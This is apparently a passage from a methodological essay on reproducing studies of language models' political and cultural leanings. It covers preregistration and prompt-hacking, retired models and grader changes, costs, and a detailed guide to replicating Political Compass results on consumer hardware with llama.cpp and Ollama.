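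Camuffo and colleagues compare choosing a model's prompt or settings by the results they give to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result. They point out that this has become easier as models have become cheaper to run. It can also happen unintentionally, because a researcher who keeps adjusting a prompt until the answers "look sensible" is selecting by result too.

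Two of the reporting standards partly address changes to the prompt. Under *GUIDE-LLM*, researchers report these changes and whether they planned them or made them after seeing interim output. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera consider it unrealistic to report every prompt tried, so they recommend summarizing what changed and how it affected the output. They accept that this doesn't prevent prompt-hacking.

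To preregister a study, researchers deposit a dated plan before the main test. The plan states the prompts, the number of runs, the rule for missing answers and the margins for a successful replication. Nguyen and Ahmad recommend fixing the system prompt in advance and reporting at least one alternative.

The plan should also state which questions to leave out. Nguyen and Ahmad suggest drawing no cultural conclusions from questions with a noise-to-signal ratio above 1. In their data, this rule would remove a median of four of the ten questions per model, and the questions removed would differ between models. Researchers who choose such a rule after seeing the map can pick the version that moves a model to where they expected it.

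Preregistration is weaker here than in a medical trial, because a researcher can run the whole study in an afternoon and register it the next day. One safeguard is to register a large pool of prompts and a rule for drawing from it, then draw using a number nobody could have known at registration, such as the result of a later public lottery. The researcher could still have tested the entire pool beforehand, but couldn't pick the prompt that gave the best result.

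Registering a study in advance also lets readers see where researchers departed from their plan. Gringras and Salahshoor registered their audit, then replaced the model that was to extract information from the papers, partly because of cost. They left out some planned analyses and missed a quality check that should have paused the work. Their paper lists these changes beside the original plan, so readers can take them into account.

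### Closed models and retired versions

Researchers can't control some settings. Feuerriegel and colleagues note that users can't set GPT-5's temperature, and that the same model may behave differently through a website and through a programming interface, partly because the system prompts differ. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that model names ending in "latest" can point to a new version without notice. In such cases, it is useful to write "unknown" or "not adjustable", because an empty field could also mean that the researcher forgot to record the setting.

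Hidden settings rule out an exact repetition, but researchers can still measure the noise. If a provider offers no seed, researchers can send the same prompt ten times and report the spread. That spread would be more informative than the seed noise of zero that Nguyen and Ahmad recorded for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They can also run an open-weight model alongside the commercial one. If the open model's score is the same six months later and the commercial model's has changed, the researchers' code is unlikely to be the cause.

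Once a provider retires a model, nobody outside the company can replicate a study that tested it or used it as a grader. Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *CARE-MH*, tried to repeat three tests of how well models respond to people seeking mental health support. They could not fully repeat one of them because the providers had withdrawn its grading models. Newer models from the same companies gave consistently lower scores to identical responses, especially for empathy and active listening. Another test's grader, GPT-4o, was still available, and the results for the same tested models were nearly identical to the originals. A change of grader could shift political scores in the same way, so a study comparing an old model with a new one needs to use the same grader for both.

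Using the same grader throughout doesn't make its labels accurate. In one of Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's examples, ten combinations of model and prompt labelled tweets by members of the US Congress as civil or uncivil. All ten sets of labels made Republicans appear more uncivil than Democrats, eight of them significantly, while the human labels showed the opposite. Repeating the study with the same models would probably have given the same wrong answer. The researchers corrected the estimates using human labels for a random sample of the tweets. The corrected estimates were within about 0.02 of the result from the full set of human labels, but they were less precise. Value studies that use a model to classify written answers need a similar check, with people labelling a random sample of the answers.

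Publishing every raw response is the best protection against the tested model being retired, because other researchers can still correct a parsing error, apply a different rule for refusals or use a new grader.

### Cost

Better designs don't always need more runs, as the comparison of 30 prompts with 100 seeds shows. The main expense comes from testing many combinations on commercial models or asking for long written answers. Nguyen and Ahmad measured seed noise with only one system prompt because running ten seeds for each of the 30 prompts would have cost too much on the commercial models.

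Timoneda and Vallejo Vera paid about $0.50 to $1.50 an hour to rent a GPU for open-weight models. At those rates, the 40 GPU-hours that Debevc and colleagues needed for their main experiment would cost $20 to $60, and the 672 GPU-hours for written answers would cost about $340 to $1,000.

Reporting takes time, and long checklists can encourage people to tick boxes without thinking. Feuerriegel and colleagues shortened their list partly because their experts raised this concern. But most of the fields in the table above need little effort, because the researcher's script already contains the model name, decoding settings, seeds and prompts, and can save them in a file with every run.

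## Can the findings be checked on hobbyist hardware?

One consumer graphics card is enough to repeat much of the published work on open-weight models, though often only with a more coarsely rounded copy of the model. The main limit is memory. A model with $N$ weights of $b$ bits each needs

$$\text{memory in bytes} = \frac{N \times b}{8}$$

Gemma 3 27B needs about 54 GB for its weights at 16 bits and 13.5 GB at 4 bits, plus working memory. Consumer graphics cards commonly have 8 to 24 GB, and a few have 32 GB.

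### What fits on one card

The table covers seven of the eight models that Debevc and colleagues tested. It omits the smallest Gemma, which fits on almost any card. The last two columns give the highest precision, out of the three, at which the whole model fits with about 2 GB to spare.

| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | 12 GB card | 24 GB card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B | 8 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB | 16-bit | 16-bit |
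| Qwen 3 8B | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24 GB | 12 GB | 6 GB | 4-bit | 8-bit |
| Qwen 3 14B | 28 GB | 14 GB | 7 GB | 4-bit | 8-bit |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB | none | 4-bit |
| Qwen 3 32B | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB | none | 4-bit |

Real "4-bit" files are somewhat larger. If a file averages 4.8 bits per weight, the 27B model takes 16.2 GB.

Most of the working memory goes to the key–value cache, which holds intermediate results for the text the model has already read. Llama 3.1 8B needs about 0.13 MB of cache per token at 16 bits. That comes to 0.5 GB for 4,096 tokens but 17 GB for the model's full 131,072-token context, which is more than the weights take up. A Political Compass question takes only a few hundred tokens, so a replicator can set a short context and use the saved memory for higher precision.

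A model too big for the graphics card can still run if the computer has enough ordinary memory, because llama.cpp and Ollama can split the model between the card and the main processor. This is much slower. If each question took 20 seconds, 30 questionnaires of 62 statements would take about ten hours, so they could run overnight.

For the largest models, a home replication usually changes the precision as well as the machine. But Debevc and colleagues also ran every model at 4 bits, using the nf4 method in the bitsandbytes library. Someone with a suitable 24 GB card could run that same version of the 27B model with the same software and compare the results with the published 4-bit ones. A replication with GGUF files would instead test whether the finding also holds for the files people run at home.

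### How local engines differ from a laboratory's setup

These are the current defaults. The llama.cpp column comes from *llama-server*, the August 2026 manual for llama.cpp's server program in the Linux distribution Debian. Ollama's sampling defaults come from its *Modelfile Reference*.

| Setting | llama.cpp server | Ollama |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Top-k | 40 | 40 |
| Top-p | 0.95 | 0.9 |
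| Min-p | 0.05 | 0 |
| Seed | Random | 0 |
| Context length | The model's own, reduced if memory is short | Depends on the card's memory |
| Chat template | From the model file | From Ollama's Modelfile |
| Reasoning | Detected from the template | The model's default |

Min-p drops every token whose probability is below a given fraction of the top token's. Neither program's defaults match the settings in the studies, so anyone replicating them has to set each setting explicitly.

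Copying the numerical settings isn't always enough, because llama.cpp applies the temperature after top-k, top-p and min-p, while other programs apply it first. In the earlier example, the four answers to the country statement had probabilities of 18%, 49%, 29% and 4%. With a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8, a program that applies the temperature first keeps only "disagree" and "agree". llama.cpp also keeps "strongly disagree", with a final probability of 14%.

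The repetition penalty also needs checking. It lowers the logits of recent tokens, by default the last 64. The README that Debian distributes with llama.cpp lists a default of 1.1, but its sample output and the newer manual both give 1.0, which turns the penalty off. On a multiple-choice test, the answer letters are recent tokens. Suppose B and C both have a logit of 20, and only C appears in the last 64 tokens. If the engine counts tokens from the prompt, a penalty of 1.1 lowers C's logit to 18.2, and an even split becomes 86% for B and 14% for C.

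llama.cpp supports integer quantization from 1.5 to 8 bits, according to Debian's description of the *llama.cpp-tools* package. If a user downloads a model from Hugging Face without specifying a quantization type, the server defaults to Q4_K_M, a 4-bit type. If the repository doesn't have one, the server downloads the first file there, whatever its precision. The same command can therefore fetch 4-bit weights for one model and 8-bit weights for another.

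Hugging Face templates are written in Jinja, which llama.cpp can run directly. Ollama uses Go's template syntax, so someone has to translate the Jinja version, and the translation may not match it. The *Modelfile Reference* shows a Llama 3.2 template that omits the date lines in Meta's own template and has no system turn when there is no system prompt. A Modelfile, Ollama's configuration file for a model, can also contain a system prompt that the user never typed.

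**Context length.** Ollama's documentation gives three different defaults. The *Modelfile Reference* gives 2,048 tokens, and the *FAQ* gives 4,096. *Context length* bases the default on the graphics card's memory, with about 4,000 tokens below 24 GB, 32,000 from 24 to 48 GB, and 256,000 above that. A Stanford computing guide also describes the 4,000-token limit on smaller cards and notes that it applies even to models that support far more. The command `ollama ps` shows the length in use.

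A single forced-choice question fits easily into 4,000 tokens, but if a researcher presents all 62 statements in one conversation and each exchange takes 250 tokens, the context is full after 16 statements. Debevc and colleagues allowed Qwen 3 up to 8,192 new tokens when it was reasoning, twice the limit on a small card. Ollama's API has options to cut or shift the conversation history when it gets too long, so the model may answer without seeing the original instructions. The llama.cpp server marks such responses as truncated. In Ollama, a lower prompt token count than expected suggests the history was cut.

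A name such as "llama3.2" is short for "llama3.2:latest", and the file behind that tag can change. Nguyen and Ahmad identify their nine local models by the date of the run, 7 July 2026, and as the "current" versions on Ollama. If a tag has since moved, the date alone isn't enough to identify the file. A hash would identify it, because it is a short code calculated from the file's contents and in practice changes if even one bit changes. The command `ollama show --modelfile` prints the hash of the weights file along with the template and settings. A replicator needs to save all of this output, since the template could change while the weights stay the same.

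### A small replication, step by step

Suppose someone with a 12 GB graphics card wants to check the average economic score of -2.73 that Debevc and colleagues reported for Gemma 3 12B without a persona.

1. Write down the claim and the margin before running anything. A claim that the model leans left needs less precision than a claim that its score is -2.73.
2. Download a file of a named quantization type, calculate its SHA-256 hash and keep a copy. Record the engine's version too, because Ollama downloads its own updates automatically on Windows and macOS.
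3. Print the exact text that the model will receive. The llama.cpp server does this through a function called `/apply-template`, and Ollama has a debugging option for it. Compare the result with the laboratory's text, character by character.
4. If the two differ, send the laboratory's complete text without a template. Ollama's *Generate a response* describes a "raw" mode for this. Check that the engine doesn't add a second start marker.
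5. Turn reasoning off, send one request at a time and disable prompt caching. Debian's README for llama.cpp warns that caching can make results vary between runs.
6. Draw 32 prompt configurations at random from the original study's set, eight for each of the four option arrangements. Keep the mix of languages, because the published average covers 14 of them and an English-only score could differ by half a point for that reason alone.
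7. Ask for one token per statement and save the probabilities of the four answer keys.
8. Repeat the test on a smaller model at 16 bits and at 4 bits, as a bridge between the two setups.
9. Calculate the scores with the study's own scoring code and compare them with the margin.

Step 7 can provide information that the study's four-key softmax leaves out, because local engines can return probabilities calculated over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the four keys have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 4% and 1%. Dividing each by their total of 90% gives the study's figures of 66.7%, 27.8%, 4.4% and 1.1%. These figures omit the remaining 10%, which is the probability that the response starts with something else, such as a refusal.

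Ollama returns at most the 20 most likely tokens. If a key isn't among them, its probability is unknown, but it can't be higher than the twentieth token's. A replicator should request the same probabilities at two temperatures. If they change, the engine is reporting them after applying the temperature, and they aren't comparable with the study's. A common mistake is to read the wrong token, since "A" and "A" with a space before it are usually different tokens.

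### Using a smaller model as a bridge

If the home score for the 12B model differs from the published one, the cause could be the 4-bit file, the template or a mistake. Gemma 3 4B helps to separate these because it fits on the card at 16 bits, the precision of the laboratory's reference run. With invented scores, the comparison might look like this:

| Model | Where | Precision | Economic score |
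|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Laboratory | 16-bit | -1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Home | 16-bit | -1.02 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Home | 4-bit GGUF | -1.20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Laboratory | 16-bit | -2.70 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Home | 4-bit GGUF | -3.00 |

The two 16-bit scores for the small model are almost the same, so the home setup probably works. Quantization changed the small model's score by 0.18 points, which makes it a plausible cause of the larger model's 0.30-point gap. But the replicator shouldn't subtract 0.18 from that gap, since quantization can affect models of different sizes differently. If the small model had scored -1.80 at home at 16 bits, the template and the model file would be the first things to check.

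The bridge test compares a GGUF file with its 16-bit original on the same political prompts, which none of the quantization studies covered earlier did. This makes it useful even to someone with no interest in the original finding. It would take one person an evening.

With 32 new prompts and a standard deviation of 1 point between prompts, the margin of error is about 0.37 points, including the uncertainty in the laboratory's own average. If the replicator reuses 32 of the original prompts, and the differences between the replicator's and the laboratory's scores on each prompt have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the margin shrinks to about 0.14 points. For this comparison, the replicator needs the laboratory's score for each prompt, not just the average.

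### Time and money

One full block in the original study covers 62 statements under each of 300 configurations, or 18,600 evaluations. All 144 blocks took about 40 GPU-hours, an average of 17 minutes per block across large and small models. A home computer that handles one request at a time will be slower. The next table uses assumed times of half a second per evaluation for a small model and three seconds for one that barely fits in memory.

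| Run | Evaluations | At 0.5 seconds | At 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 configurations, one model and precision | 1,984 | 17 minutes | 1.7 hours |
| The same at three precisions | 5,952 | 50 minutes | 5 hours |
| One full block | 18,600 | 2.6 hours | 15.5 hours |
| The whole main experiment | 2,678,400 | 15.5 days | 93 days |

Electricity costs little. A computer that draws 350 watts for ten hours uses 3.5 kilowatt-hours, or 70 cents' worth at 20 cents each.

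Written answers take much longer. At 30 tokens per second, a 200-token answer takes about 7 seconds, so 32 questionnaires take just under 4 hours. If the model also writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the total rises to about 40 hours.

### Which findings a home check can test

Large differences within one model are the easiest to check, because a small shift from quantization can't hide them.

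| Finding by Debevc and colleagues | Published size | Home check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B moves between Marxist and laissez-faire personas | 14.4 points | Easy, even at 4 bits |
| An authoritarian-left persona moves economic answers but not social ones | 84% against 47% of answers in the requested direction, for Gemma 3 12B | Easy, even at 4 bits |
| The language shifts the score | Often 0.5 to 0.8 points | About 200 configurations per language |
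| Precision has a small effect | The smallest of the settings tested | Only for models that fit at 16 bits |
| Reasoning moves Qwen 3 to the left | 0.33 points | Several days |

The authoritarian-left result is a good candidate for a home replication. When Debevc and colleagues gave models this persona, the economic answers moved left, but for seven of the eight models at most half of the social answers moved in the authoritarian direction. The models rarely refused to answer. Gemma 3 27B, for example, answered but rejected "an eye for an eye" in favour of rehabilitation. The researchers can't tell whether the cause is the training data, safety training or the questionnaire. A replication couldn't settle that either, but it could show whether the pattern also appears in other model families.

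With 200 configurations per language, the difference between two languages has a standard error of 0.1 points if the standard deviation is again 1 point. Using the same configurations in both languages would reduce the standard error. Testing two languages takes 24,800 evaluations, or about 3.4 hours at half a second each.

Some checks don't need a graphics card. Debevc and colleagues found 18 economic and 43 social statements in the Political Compass Test, while an earlier reconstruction of the scoring formula found 17 and 45. The counts differ because of one statement that may be either economic or social and another that may not count at all. Anyone can settle each case by taking the test on the website twice, changing only the answer to that statement.

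If a finding reappears on a 4-bit home model, it holds across a change of precision and engine, so it is more general than the original study showed. A failure to reproduce it is less conclusive, because the finding may still be correct for the 16-bit weights. Renting a larger card for an hour or two to run those weights is then a better test than repeating the 4-bit run.

Hobbyists can't check claims about the weights of closed models on home hardware. Anyone can send the same prompts to a commercial service, but a different score may only mean that the provider has changed the model. Testing another company's model locally can't replace testing the closed one. Local models have an advantage for long-term checks, though. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera describe a study by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling that repeated the same text-labelling tasks over several months. The commercial models' results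 varied more between runs than those of human coders, while a locally installed Llama model's results varied less.

### What laboratories could release

Debevc and colleagues have published their code and data and plan to archive fixed versions of both. Nguyen and Ahmad plan to release theirs. The most useful additions for a home replication would be the full text of every prompt as the model received it, the hash of every model file, and the four answer probabilities for every question.

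The main experiment by Debevc and colleagues produced about 10.7 million probabilities, which fit into 43 MB at four bytes each. A replicator could use them to compare individual answers and find out whether a gap comes from a few statements or from all of them.

A laboratory could also publish a short setup test, such as ten prompts for a model with 4 billion weights or fewer, with the expected probabilities at 16 bits. Differences of a percentage point or two would be normal, because engines round differently. A difference of 20 points would reveal a wrong template or file within a minute, before the replicator spent a night on the full run.
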